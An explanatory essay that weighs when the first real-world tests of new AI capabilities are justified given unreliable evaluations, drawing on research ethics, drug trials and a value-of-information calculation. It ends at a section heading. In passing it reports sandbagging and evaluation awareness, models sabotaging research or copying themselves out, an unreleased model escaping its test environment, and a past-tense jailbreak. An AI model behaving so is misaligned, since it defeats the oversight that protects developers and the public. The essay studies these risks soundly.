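# Justifying the first tests of new AI capabilities when evaluations are unreliable

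## What a first test is and why evaluations cannot settle it in advance

A first test of a new AI capability is the first use in which that capability can affect real people or real systems, whether the company running it calls it a trial, a pilot or a deployment. The question of how to justify a first test arises mostly with frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time, because they keep acquiring abilities that nobody has yet observed in use.

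Suppose a company has trained a model that can find security flaws in software and write code to exploit them. Both defenders and thieves want it. The model's test scores look tolerable, but the company's own staff doubt that the scores predict what will happen once customers have it. The company can withhold the model, try it on a small scale, or release it. Withholding it forgoes any good it would have done and teaches the company little about how it behaves in use. Releasing it exposes everybody to the risk at once. A small trial exposes fewer people, but the company still cannot quantify the risk to them.

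The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the policymaker's version of this bind an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society vulnerable. Developers have a further problem, because some of the missing evidence will not exist until somebody uses the model.

### From a threat to a score to a decision

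Most of what a developer knows beforehand comes from proxy evaluations, which test a model on substitute tasks or conditions so that the developer can infer how it will perform or behave in real use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding what safeguards a model needs, describes its automated evaluations as measuring "proxies" for whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so the details below describe the April 2025 version. That version's treatment of biological weapons shows how many inferences a developer must make to get from a feared harm to a decision about safeguards.

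The chain begins with a threat model, an account of how the harm would come about. Here a "novice", anyone with a basic relevant technical background, uses the AI model to create a known biological or chemical threat. The model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it gives such a person meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The inference at this step is that OpenAI has picked the right person and the right route. If harm comes by a route that the threat model omits, the later steps will not catch it.

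The next step is the substitute task, in which the model answers questions that domain experts have written about five stages of making a biological threat (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release), including how to troubleshoot laboratory processes. OpenAI also tests whether the model can work directly with tools, such as by ordering precursor materials online. The inference is that a model that answers well would make a real difference to an inexperienced person in a laboratory. That may be true, but the test involves no novices or pathogens, so it does not measure that difference. An uplift trial, which compares what people achieve with and without an AI model, comes closer to measuring it but takes far more time and money.

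OpenAI scores a model by running it at its most capable settings, in a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the best available scaffolding (the software through which a model plans and uses tools). Trying to bring out a model's best performance in this way is called elicitation. The inference is that an adversary could get no more out of the model than the testers did. OpenAI does not fully rely on this inference, and regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

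OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attack on the model by human experts. If it finds that the model has crossed, it also judges whether the planned safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. This process depends on inferring that a test score corresponds to the ability described in the threshold, and that this ability, with these safeguards in place, poses an acceptable risk.

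The reasoning is weakest when scores are low. If a model stays under the indicative threshold, the group may recommend no further action. But the score is only a lower bound on the model's capability, so the true capability could still be above the threshold. OpenAI states that it allows for this uncertainty, and the group weighs the soundness of the tests along with the scores. The evaluation therefore informs the decision but doesn't settle it, and people rely on judgement for the rest, which may well be reasonable.

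### Three limits on what a test can show

Part of the trouble is the meaning of "capability". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes up a philosophical definition under which a system can do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". It also separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully displaying it. Tests record performance, although thresholds are about competence.

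Bengio and colleagues call the resulting shortfall an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. They name three limits.

Many tests mismeasure what a model can do. A model can reach the right answer in a multiple-choice exam by a shortcut, or may have memorised questions it saw during training. Faults in the test can also change the score. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence for AI progress, distinguishes a model's ability from the score used to measure it, and cites benchmark audits in which defective questions or irrelevant wording changed the results while the ability stayed the same. The Frontier Model Forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, guidance from an industry body, notes that a model may respond differently to a question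 about making an explosive device and one about homemade fireworks, though both probe for the same hazard.

Scores can also be too low. Experimenters have observed "sandbagging", in which a model performs worse during an evaluation than in other contexts. Models have also become more likely to show evaluation awareness, the recognition that a task is a test, which may change how they behave. Readers can check studies for some of these problems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) grades studies partly on whether a test separates its target from similar traits (such as strategic deception from flattery of the user) and whether the researchers have addressed simpler explanations such as memorisation. Meeting these criteria makes a measurement more believable, but does not establish that it predicts how the model will behave in real use.

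The second limit is that benchmark scores lack external validity, meaning that they do not reliably predict behaviour outside the test. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of language models that researchers had adjusted to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts. In a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. The warmth study is stronger evidence because the two groups' scores were so similar that no pass mark on those benchmarks would have separated them. Neither study concerns catastrophic misuse, for which comparable data from real use are scarce.

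The third limit is that no test anticipates every failure. General-purpose models have too many uses to test them all, and small changes to a request can matter. For example, researchers got past a model's safety training by rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) adds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature, particularly for frontier systems, whose capabilities depend on the prompt, the tools and the other systems around them. It also finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse a system.

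Better questions and harder elicitation can reduce measurement errors, and more realistic conditions can bring an evaluation closer to real use. These improvements don't help with unforeseen failures, because nobody can write an evaluation for a failure that nobody has thought of. Any developer that intends to use a model will therefore have to run a first test without fully knowing how the model will behave. The developer can choose when to run the test, at what scale and whom to expose to it.

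### Two meanings of success

A developer who hopes that a first test will succeed may mean that the capability will work, so that people get what they wanted from it, or that using it will do no serious harm. A capability can easily succeed in one sense and not the other. Software that writes attack code, for example, does the most damage when it works perfectly, while a chatbot that gives medical advice does damage when it fails.

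"No serious harm" also has to be judged against a baseline. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that evaluators consider marginal risk, the danger a system adds beyond what is already available, for example through a web search. It accepts that absolute risk is a better measure in some cases, such as harmful bias. The choice can change the conclusion, because a model that gives a would-be poisoner only information he could have found with a search engine adds no marginal risk even though it has helped him.

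A weak proxy can overstate or understate either kind of success. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes how an agent (a model set up to act through software tools) can score well on a test without having the underlying ability, or score badly because incidental failures hide an ability it has. The consequences of each error depend on the question the developer was asking.

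| Error in the proxy | Does the capability work? | Will its use do serious harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Score too high | The developer launches a product that lets its users down | The developer restricts or withholds a model that could not have done the feared harm |
| Score too low | The developer shelves something useful | The developer releases a dangerous ability without the safeguards it needs |

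One inflated score can therefore make people overconfident in the product and too cautious about the hazard. Tests of safeguards are also proxies, but an inflated score on them can lead to too little caution. For example, a filter that blocks every attack in the test set may fail to block an attack written in the past tense.

Developers can make evaluations more realistic, but past a certain point they cannot do so without starting the real-world use that the evaluation was meant to clear. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* argues for supplementing benchmarks with long, messy, real-world tasks. It discusses an earlier experiment in which the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had the model Claude manage a small office shop with real customers, stock and money. The experiment provides richer evidence than a quiz, but it is also a first test on a very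 small scale.

### The stages before the public launch

A frontier model passes through four stages. In training, the developer builds the model's abilities from large amounts of data and then refines them. In internal deployment, the developer uses the model for its own real work before any release. In limited deployment, a restricted group uses the model while the developer monitors it and can stop its use. In general release, the model becomes available to the public or to any paying customer. These stages can repeat or overlap, because developers go back and retrain models, and a company may use one version internally while it sells another.

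Each stage exposes more people than the last, and mistakes mostly become harder to undo. A company can shut down an online service, but it cannot recall a model after publishing its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) for download.

*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by the outside evaluator METR, gives reasons not to place the first test at limited deployment or general release. METR argues that a powerful AI model can endanger third parties while its maker merely possesses it or uses it in-house. Thieves could steal the weights, or employees could secretly misuse the model. The model could also pursue unintended goals during training or internal use, and sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's hardware. A test just before launch would come too late to prevent any of this. METR contrasts these risks with those of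 ordinary products such as cars, toys and medical devices, where testing before sale makes sense because the main risk falls on the buyer.

METR compares AI more closely to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society demands security long before deployment. It asks developers to forecast the abilities of future models, to secure and monitor models internally, and at a minimum to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. It still wants them to test before release, which it considers probably necessary but certainly not sufficient.

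In January 2025 this was largely an argument from possibility. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) has since reported a case in which limited internal use of a model built for long-running tasks produced failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, used what it had learned to build new evaluations and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

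The July episode supports METR's worry about unwanted actions by models, but it isn't evidence about theft or rogue employees. OpenAI took it as a reason to value iterative deployment, or learning from use in steps, and internal use did reveal what the evaluations had missed. In METR's view, those same weeks were a period of risk that the public knew nothing about. Both readings seem right, and together they imply that the first test happens inside the company, weeks or months before a launch.

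OpenAI's policy partly addresses this. Its April 2025 framework covers significant agents that the company deploys only internally, if they represent a substantial increase in capability. It also requires safeguards during development for its highest ("Critical") thresholds. Even an evaluation can become a first test if the model gets out of its test environment, as when an unreleased OpenAI model reached external systems during internal cyber testing in 2026.

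### What a justification has to answer

A developer may set out its reasons for going ahead in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Outsiders have few ways to check the conclusion. Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. The company that stands to gain from the test usually decides whether to run it, so the content of the argument matters even more.

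In that argument, the developer has to explain why the test needs real people or real systems, when a better laboratory test might answer the same question more safely. It has to identify who is exposed, including people who did not sign up, such as the owner of a server that an agent can reach. It should also state what it expects to learn. The value of information is the expected gain from making a decision after seeing a test result instead of before. If the developer would release the model whatever the result, that value is zero and the people in the trial bear a risk for nothing. The developer should set a stopping rule, a condition fixed in advance for halting the trial, and give somebody the authority to apply it. Before the first user arrives, it should also record how likely it thinks the capability is to work and how likely it is to do serious harm, because afterwards almost any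 outcome can pass for the one it expected.

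## Ethical arguments for testing under acknowledged uncertainty

Engineers and doctors had to try new things on people despite weak evidence long before AI developers did, and ethicists have written at length about when doing so is acceptable. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) proposes treating the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society. On this view, whoever introduces the technology owes the public much of what a medical researcher owes a volunteer.

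Van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people haven't operated it enough to judge its benefits and risks from experience. Google Glass (spectacles with a built-in computer) was experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a familiar design isn't. A technology can be familiar in one respect and experimental in another. When he wrote, engineers had run nuclear reactors for more than fifty years but had hardly any experience of storing waste that must be kept safely for up to 10,000 years. Similarly, an AI company may know a great deal about running a chatbot but nothing about running one that can spend its users' money.

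Van de Poel, drawing partly on Karl Popper, proposes introducing a technology gradually in a limited part of society, watching what happens and correcting it. He thinks trying to predict the effects better beforehand is worthwhile but limited, because of a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. People can change a technology early on, before they know its effects, but by the time they know them it may be too entrenched to change. Better prediction still leaves surprises, and it can draw attention to gripping but unlikely scenarios, such as tiny robots that copy themselves until they have consumed the planet. The objection about unlikely scenarios is weaker for AI, because an unreleased model has already got out of its test environment.

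On van de Poel's view, introducing a technology is an experiment whether or not anyone calls it one, because unforeseen effects are likely even after every reasonable effort to foresee them. This is a good argument for experimenting deliberately rather than carelessly. But it doesn't justify experimenting at all if the developer could leave the technology alone, so van de Poel also needs conditions for when an experiment is acceptable.

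### How medical ethics yields sixteen conditions

The best-known condition for experiments on people is informed consent, and the engineering ethicists Martin and Schinzinger proposed applying it to technology. Van de Poel finds this unworkable. Nobody can identify everyone a technology might affect, and requiring each person's consent would let any one of them veto it, however much the others stood to gain. A patient can refuse a pill without stopping other patients from taking it, but the neighbours of a chemical plant all share the risk of an explosion. The information a rational person would want before consenting may also not exist. Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a representative group could consent on everyone's behalf. Van de Poel replies that requiring the group to be unanimous would bring back the veto, and that it is doubtful whether a majority's agreement would still be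 informed consent.

He therefore worked from the broader principles of medical ethics that Beauchamp and Childress set out: non-maleficence (not inflicting harm), beneficence (doing good), respect for autonomy (people's capacity to choose for themselves) and justice (fair shares and fair procedures). He took three codes for research on people, the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the US Common Rule, and labelled each article with the principle behind it. He then grouped similar obligations and asked whether each still made sense outside a clinic.

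Some conditions in the research ethics codes needed little change, such as the Nuremberg requirement that no other method could yield the knowledge. Others had to be replaced. The codes require qualified experimenters, but a new technology often has no single experimenter, so van de Poel asks for a clear division of responsibilities. The codes also require benefits to outweigh risks. He asks only for a reasonable expectation of social benefit, because nobody can calculate the ratio of two unknown quantities.

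| Principle | What the experiment needs |
|---|---|
| Non-maleficence | No other reasonable way to learn; monitoring that respects privacy; ability and willingness to adapt or stop; containment of risks; deliberate scaling up; flexibility, to avoid locking society in; no damage to resilience |
| Beneficence | A reasonable expectation of social benefit; clear responsibilities |
| Respect for autonomy | Information for subjects; approval by democratically legitimate bodies; influence for subjects over the experiment; freedom to withdraw |
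| Justice | Exclusion, extra protection or particular benefit for vulnerable people; fair shares of hazards and benefits; reversal of harm, or compensation where that is impossible |

This derivation shows where the list comes from, but it can't show that the list is complete. Even the underlying principles have changed over time, since the Nuremberg Code has no specific obligations of justice. Van de Poel does not intend the conditions as a checklist. He treats them as prima facie duties, which bind unless a stronger moral reason overrides them. A developer in a hurry can always claim to have a stronger reason, but it would at least have to name the condition it was overriding, and outsiders could then challenge that claim.

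### The conditions that matter most when tests are weak

The requirement that there be no other reasonable way to learn is a problem for developers who argue that their tests are poor and that they can learn more only from real use. For example, a company that has tried an agent on ten simulated mailboxes should explain why it didn't try a thousand.

Monitoring has to look for harms that the earlier tests missed. If a company builds its alarms from the same threat model as its evaluations, the alarms will miss the same harms. It is therefore worth supplementing automated alarms with open-ended reporting, in which users and outsiders can describe anything that went wrong. Monitoring an AI product can also mean reading what people typed into it, which is why van de Poel includes privacy in this condition.

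He asks for willingness to stop as well as the possibility of stopping. A company that can easily shut down its service may be unwilling to once it has promised customers a launch date.

Containment depends less than the other safeguards on knowing what will go wrong. A spending limit caps the loss whether the cause is an agent's misjudgement, a software bug or fraud. But containment still requires knowing the channels through which harm could travel, since a spending limit does not reduce the harm from a leaked letter. Van de Poel accepts that nobody can guarantee the absence of unknown harms in an experiment, so he asks for containment as far as reasonably possible.

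Scaling up deliberately helps developers avoid large-scale harm and learn more, but only if they wait for the results of each increase before making the next, rather than following a fixed launch schedule. Even then, a trial of a hundred users without incident reveals little about a harm that affects one person in ten thousand, and some problems may appear only when many agents interact.

Van de Poel splits informed consent into two conditions, with the developer informing individuals and a democratically legitimate body giving or withholding approval on everyone's behalf. Even when the risks are unknown, a developer can tell people how weak its evaluations were and which harms it could not rule out. Collective approval keeps one person from blocking a test that would benefit many, but a majority might sacrifice a few people for the general good. The conditions on influence, withdrawal, vulnerable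 people and fairness are meant to prevent that.

### What first-in-human drug trials add

Drug researchers face a similar problem when they first give a new compound to people. They rely on animal studies, which have a poor record of predicting human results. Kimmelman and London (2011) report in *Predicting Harms and Benefits in Translational Trials* that only 5% of cancer products entering trials are eventually licensed. But in late-stage cancer trials, new treatments have proved better than existing ones about as often as worse, which suggests that experts' expectations at that stage are roughly fair. Most of the trouble lies in the step from animals to people. Lavery (2011), in a commentary on their paper titled *How Can Institutional Review Boards Best Interpret Preclinical Data?*, calls that step "a leap of faith", no matter how good the data are.

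Kimmelman and London think ethics committees could reduce the uncertainty of moving from animals to humans by asking harder questions about the animal studies. Committees could ask whether the treatment caused the effect in the animals, since one review found that only 12% of studies assigned animals to groups at random and only 14% hid the assignment from whoever judged the outcome. They could also ask whether the experiment represented the patients. AstraZeneca developed a stroke drug partly on rodents with normal blood pressure, which may have raised false hopes for it. Finally, committees could ask whether the effect appeared under varied conditions. A review of ten drugs for protecting the brain found that researchers had tested only two in both rodents and higher species. Unpublished failures also inflated the apparent effect of stroke treatments in animals by about 30%.

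Each question has an AI counterpart. A developer can ask whether a model scored well because it was capable or because it had already seen the test questions, whether the tested version had the tools and permissions that customers will give it, and whether anyone left disappointing results unreported.

Kimmelman and London also criticise "evidential conservatism", the habit of judging a drug only by studies of that drug. Nobody proposes a first trial without encouraging animal results, so those results do little to distinguish the drugs that will work from those that won't. The record of similar drugs can be more informative. Eli Lilly designed semagacestat, an Alzheimer's drug, to reduce the production of a protein called amyloid-β. Eight other drugs aimed at amyloid had failed in randomised trials or proved too toxic. In semagacestat's trial, the patients who took it developed dementia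 earlier and had more skin cancer. Kimmelman and London allow that some variant of the approach might still work, so the record justified lower expectations but not a ban.

Choosing which drugs count as similar takes judgement, and they offer no formula, but they recommend grouping drugs by the causal claim each relies on, here that lowering amyloid slows dementia. An AI agent would be more usefully compared with earlier agents that had the same permissions than with earlier models that got the same benchmark scores. AI has a shorter record than medicine and its products change faster, but a developer can still report how often its evaluations of earlier models turned out to be right. For OpenAI, that count should include the failures it says its tests missed in 2026.

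Kimmelman has also described the gap between laboratory and trial as a distance. *Designing Preclinical Studies in Germline Gene Editing* quotes his view that a first trial should never exceed "a modest translational distance". A developer can apply this by choosing a first use that closely resembles what it has tested. For example, it might give an agent that has practised on simulated accounts read-only access to real ones.

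### When participants are unlikely to benefit

Doctors who assign patients to treatments at random often appeal to clinical equipoise, which is genuine uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. Under equipoise, no patient receives care that is known to be worse. One could extend this argument to first tests of a new AI capability, claiming that it is fair to try the capability because nobody knows whether it will help or hurt.

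In *Extending Clinical Equipoise to Phase 1 Trials Involving Patients*, Anderson and Kimmelman (2010) argued against this extension for first-in-human drug trials with patients. Based on the evidence behind such trials and the way researchers design them, they provisionally concluded that the hope of treatment cannot generally justify the risks, and that the social value of the research has to do so. They thought that a framework for weighing risk against social value still had to be developed. The decisive difference seems to be that experts have little evidence on either side before a first trial, whereas equipoise involves evidence on both. If most earlier candidates have failed, uncertainty about a new one does not justify treating its odds of success as even.

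Equipoise is an odd fit for a software company. *Equipoise* (2020) points out that the clinical version rests on the special duties of physicians, which makes it seem irrelevant to research by economists, psychologists and others who have no patients.

Kimmelman (2012), in *A theoretical framework for early human studies*, explains why the design of early trials also matters. Before the first trial, researchers may not know what effects a drug will have or how probable each one is. They also don't know how to use it, including the right dose, timing, patients and accompanying treatments. Kimmelman calls this package an "intervention ensemble". Early trials have to find a package that works and the limits beyond which it stops working. To find those limits, researchers must give some participants too little of the drug and others too much.

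They can't say beforehand who will be harmed, but they should expect that somebody will. Kimmelman holds that it is unjust to benefit one patient by harming another, so he concludes that the prospect of treatment can't justify the risk. That risk is substantial, with a 0.5% chance of drug-related death in early cancer trials. He admits that his conclusion is unsettling, because it means that exposing patients to a serious risk of death can sometimes be ethical even when they aren't expected to benefit.

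Only the knowledge it yields can make a test under uncertainty ethical, so a trial that yields none is very hard to defend. In an early trial of a gene therapy for Parkinson's disease, investigators changed only the dose, and only by one step. The later randomised trial missed its main goal, though some secondary results were good. The investigators then suspected that they had followed patients too briefly or treated too few areas of the brain. Kimmelman argues that a broader early trial might have answered these questions and spared later patients the burden of an ineffective treatment. Researchers can estimate beforehand how much a trial is likely to teach them, so they have little excuse for running one that could not teach them much.

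Kimmelman and London reach the same position on cell transplants for Parkinson's disease, where seven randomised trials of surgical treatments meant to protect or replace brain cells had produced no positive result. They would start with patients who have less to lose by taking part, and would tell volunteers plainly that benefit is unlikely. *The unique status of first-in-human studies* warns that people tend to assume science is beneficial, so reviewers need a systematic way to assess the social value that researchers claim. A technology company's claim that it will learn from deployment deserves the same scrutiny.

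Unlike participants in early drug trials, users in AI pilots often benefit immediately. A programmer whose assistant saves an hour on the first day has a reason to take part, whatever the developer learns. The requirement that a test produce knowledge is therefore less strict for willing users. It still applies fully to anyone who bears the risk without benefiting, and to trials of a capability that may well not work.

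### Raising the risk as uncertainty falls

In *The Risk-Escalation Model*, Hey and Kimmelman (2014) consider whether first trials should pursue benefit for volunteers, put avoiding harm first, or aim somewhere in between. Their example is cell therapy for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles. They propose a maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and would reapply it with each new group of participants and each new trial. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal's *Editor's Pick* summarises the result as a slow build-up towards the greatest benefit as uncertainty diminishes. If the feared outcome doesn't occur in the early groups at a low dose, a somewhat higher dose becomes acceptable.

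*Reprioritizing Risk and Benefit* objects to cautious dose escalation on behalf of the volunteers. Most people in early cancer trials hope to get better, but cautious escalation ensures that some of them will receive doses too low to help, even if the drug works. This objection is serious for a dying patient who can't wait for the next trial, but much weaker for a customer who can use a safer form of the same AI feature a few months later.

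Maximin compares options by their worst outcomes, so it is difficult to apply to AI when a developer does not know what those outcomes are. The practical substitute is to limit what the system can reach at each step. Maximin also cannot settle whether to test at all. The worst outcome of not testing a new shopping agent is that people continue to do their own shopping, so a developer who followed the rule strictly would never test it. The rule helps developers choose between trials once there is a case for running one.

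### Why AI may not fit the drug model

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask whether governments could regulate frontier AI as the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. That system, which they call approval regulation, combines compulsory testing with a regulator's power to refuse approval. It works for drugs because a regulator can identify the product and the company, see what tests the company has run, and measure the risks. They doubt that frontier AI meets these conditions yet, and their reasons are relevant to voluntary pilots as well as to law.

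Unlike a drug molecule, an AI model may change after its trial, because developers and customers can retrain it or connect it to new software, and either step can alter its risks. This also makes it hard to combine evidence from different users, who may be using different products. The best response is to test and approve a configuration, meaning a given version of the model with given tools and permissions, and to treat a significant change as a new first test. Kimmelman's account of drugs suggests that this is closer to medical practice than it seems, since a drug trial also tests a package rather than a molecule alone. The burden of repeated testing would fall on companies that update their products every few weeks.

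Uncertainty about the harms themselves is a deeper objection. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage and have established ways to measure it. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for frontier AI, and some harms can't be assigned a probability. Carpenter and Ezell note that finance had a similar blind spot before the 2008 crisis, when stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

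This counts heavily against copying drug approval. It counts less against van de Poel's approach, because he designed his conditions for unknown harms. But his method assumes that early failures will be small enough to survive and visible enough to learn from. Carpenter and Ezell raise the same worry about incremental learning in regulation, because the most severe harms may leave a situation that is hard to escape. Where such harms are possible, even a small trial is safe only to the extent that it is contained.

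Harm from AI can also spread, because thieves can use even an unreleased model, whereas a failed drug mostly goes unused. Responsibility is often divided between the company that builds a model and another that offers it to the public. The second company may change the safeguards without the expertise or confidential information needed to test the result. Van de Poel's demand for clear responsibilities addresses this in principle, but someone still has to get the companies to agree on who does what.

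Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. American drug law began in 1906 with powers to inspect and remove medicines already on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s and a requirement to prove effectiveness in 1962, after crises and advances in pharmacology and statistics. AI regulators might likewise learn from lighter rules and better tests. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, however, and it still has gaps. For new drugs approved in 2008, companies promised 85 follow-up studies, and five years later they had completed 26. Cancer World's *Is first-in-human clinical research always ethical?* reports an argument by Kimmelman and his student Carole Federico that reviewers often approve first trials without significant evidence that the drug will work. Developers who promise to release now and study later, or who cite medicine as proof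 that review works, should expect questions about these unfinished studies and poorly supported trials.

### People who never agreed to take part

Testing an AI agent that sends emails affects recipients who never agreed to take part. Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, shows that experiments on people who haven't agreed to them are already common. Companies test self-driving cars on public roads and run A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a service, on millions of people who may not know it. A university researcher doing much the same thing would have to follow research-ethics rules. Mollen finds no meaningful difference that justifies this gap, and warns that researchers can exploit it by working with partners whom the rules don't cover. He wants the same ethical demands to apply across these kinds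 of research.

Equal rules would help, but they would not give a developer the consent of bystanders. Van de Poel would instead have a legitimate public body approve the test and rely on his other conditions to protect individuals. A developer can also keep bystanders out of the system's reach, make the system identify itself to them and compensate them if it harms them. These measures don't amount to consent, but they reduce how much the developer imposes on bystanders without it.

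Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues (2025) turn van de Poel's sixteen conditions into procedures for schools in *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions*, which he co-wrote. The demands vary across six levels of automation, from a teacher in full control to software that runs the lesson. Researchers would consult the people affected, then run small controlled tests and finally larger field experiments. The paper recommends this sequence for the lower levels and would make it compulsory from the fourth level up, where the teacher begins to hand oversight to the software. From that level, researchers would also have to actively ask pupils and teachers about problems, since the teacher may no longer notice them. If early stages showed that a school was becoming dependent on the technology, the ethics committee could refer the next stage to a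 public body. Dekker and colleagues do not test whether these procedures catch harm, but they do answer the charge that van de Poel's list is too abstract to use.

Van de Poel's conditions about influence and withdrawal are harder to meet in workplaces. Mollen cites research on online platforms that experiment with workers' pay and careers, mostly without any mechanism to ensure that the workers benefit. A worker may be able to leave such an experiment only by giving up the income. An employer piloting an AI manager could better meet the conditions by letting staff refuse without penalty and giving their elected representatives a say in when the pilot stops. Neither step would protect customers or job applicants, who may be subject to the same system.

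### An imagined pilot

Suppose a company has built an agent that works inside people's email, calendar and bank accounts. It has passed most of its tests on simulated accounts, including attempts to hijack it with instructions hidden in emails. The company now invites 500 paying customers to use it in a six-week pilot. The agent may answer messages, book travel and make payments of up to $200 without asking. Staff will watch the logs, customers can disconnect it at any time, and the sign-up page describes the known risks fairly. The company has already announced that the general release will come two weeks after the pilot ends.

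The pilot does well on monitoring, on information for its users and on their freedom to withdraw. It fails on other ways to learn, because the company could first have let the agent draft its actions in real accounts and compared the drafts with what the customers did. That would have exposed many errors of judgement at almost no risk, though it would not have shown how other people respond to the agent's messages. Containment is partial, because the payment limit caps each loss but nothing prevents the agent from making many small payments or forwarding a confidential letter.

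The launch date is the biggest weakness in the case for the pilot. The company can disconnect the agent in seconds, but it has shown little willingness to let the results delay the release. Going from 500 customers to all of them in two weeks isn't deliberate scaling up either. If no result would change the plan, the company can't justify the pilot by what it would learn, only by the benefit to the customers themselves.

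The people who write to customers don't get that benefit. A customer's sister may have sent news of an illness, and a small supplier may lose an order because the agent misread an invoice. These people aren't informed about the pilot, can't influence it and can't withdraw from it, and the company's refund policy covers only customers. The pilot therefore fails on fairness and compensation. It also fails on legitimate approval, because only the company's managers have approved it.

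The company could fix many of these problems. It could begin by having the agent only write drafts, then let it act only when the customer confirms each step, and then allow unsupervised messages between customers who have all agreed. It could add a total spending limit, label the agent's messages, compensate outsiders and drop the launch date until the results are in. The agent would still read letters from people who never agreed to it, and the company would have to argue that the likely benefit outweighs that intrusion. It could also give an outside panel the power to review and delay the plan. But a panel the company appoints is not democratically legitimate, however independent its members, so the company cannot meet that condition by itself.

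## Calculating what a trial can show and when it is worth running

The value of information in the imagined email pilot was zero because the company had already settled its launch date. When a trial's result could change the decision, a developer can estimate the trial's value from a few numbers. It will have to guess most of them, but an example shows which guesses matter.

### A worked case

Suppose releasing a capability would bring society 100 units of benefit if the capability is safe and 1,500 units of harm if it is hazardous. The developer puts the chance of a hazard at 10%. The expected value of immediate release is then 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,500 = −60. Withholding the capability is worth 0, so without more information the developer should withhold it. Release breaks even when the chance of a hazard is 100/1,600, or 6.25%, so to justify release the developer needs evidence that would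 lower its estimate below that level.

The developer could run a trial at 1% of full exposure. If gains and losses shrink in proportion, the trial's expected net loss is 1% of 60, or 0.6. Suppose the trial raises a false alarm 5% of the time when the capability is safe. The table compares a trial that detects a real hazard 80% of the time with one that detects it 20% of the time, assuming the developer releases the capability after a clean result and withholds it after an alarm.

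| Outcome | Chance with 80% detection | Chance with 20% detection | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, clean result | 85.5% | 85.5% | +100 |
| Safe, false alarm | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0 |
| Hazardous, clean result | 2% | 8% | −1,500 |
| Hazardous, alarm | 8% | 2% | 0 |

With 80% detection, the plan is worth 85.5 − 30 = 55.5, or about 55 after the cost of the trial. A clean result lowers the chance of a hazard to 2.3%, which is low enough to justify release. With 20% detection, a clean result lowers it only to 8.6%, and release would still lose money on average. The developer should therefore withhold the capability whatever the trial shows, so the trial costs 0.6 and has no benefit. This calculation supports the ethical objection to uninformative trials.

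The weak trial can lose more than the 0.6 it wastes, because a developer who treats a clean result as permission to release moves from a plan worth 0 to one worth about −35. In the worked example, a trial has to detect at least 43% of hazards before a clean result can justify release. Real detection rates are hard to know, and they can fall quickly. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a theoretical model of tests for dangerous abilities. In one scenario, the chance of missing an AI model that had crossed a danger threshold rose from about 10% to 40% when the tests became less sensitive just beyond the threshold. In the worked example, that change would cut the value of the trial from about 70 to about 25.

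The calculation so far assumes that the trial is nearly harmless. Suppose instead that a hazardous capability would do half of its full damage, or 750, during the trial, for example by letting an agent copy itself onto outside servers. That adds an expected loss of 75, which is more than the 55.5 that the better trial could gain, so the trial is no longer worth running. It would be worth running only if the harm during the trial stayed below about 38% of the full loss.

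The trial's value also depends on the developer's starting estimate. If the developer thought a hazard only 2% likely, immediate release would be worth 68. A clean result would then only confirm its decision to release, so all of the trial's value would come from alarms.

A wider spread of outcomes makes a trial more valuable even when the average stays the same. If the gain were 200 and the loss 2,400, immediate release would still be worth −60, but the better trial would be worth about 122. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, derives a similar result for firms deciding whether to deploy AI, pilot it or wait. Greater uncertainty about future models raises the value of piloting and waiting, but it doesn't change the value of immediate deployment if the payoff rises linearly with the quality of the technology. Tewari is an investor and his model concerns a firm's own returns, but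 the same reasoning applies to harm.

### When to stop

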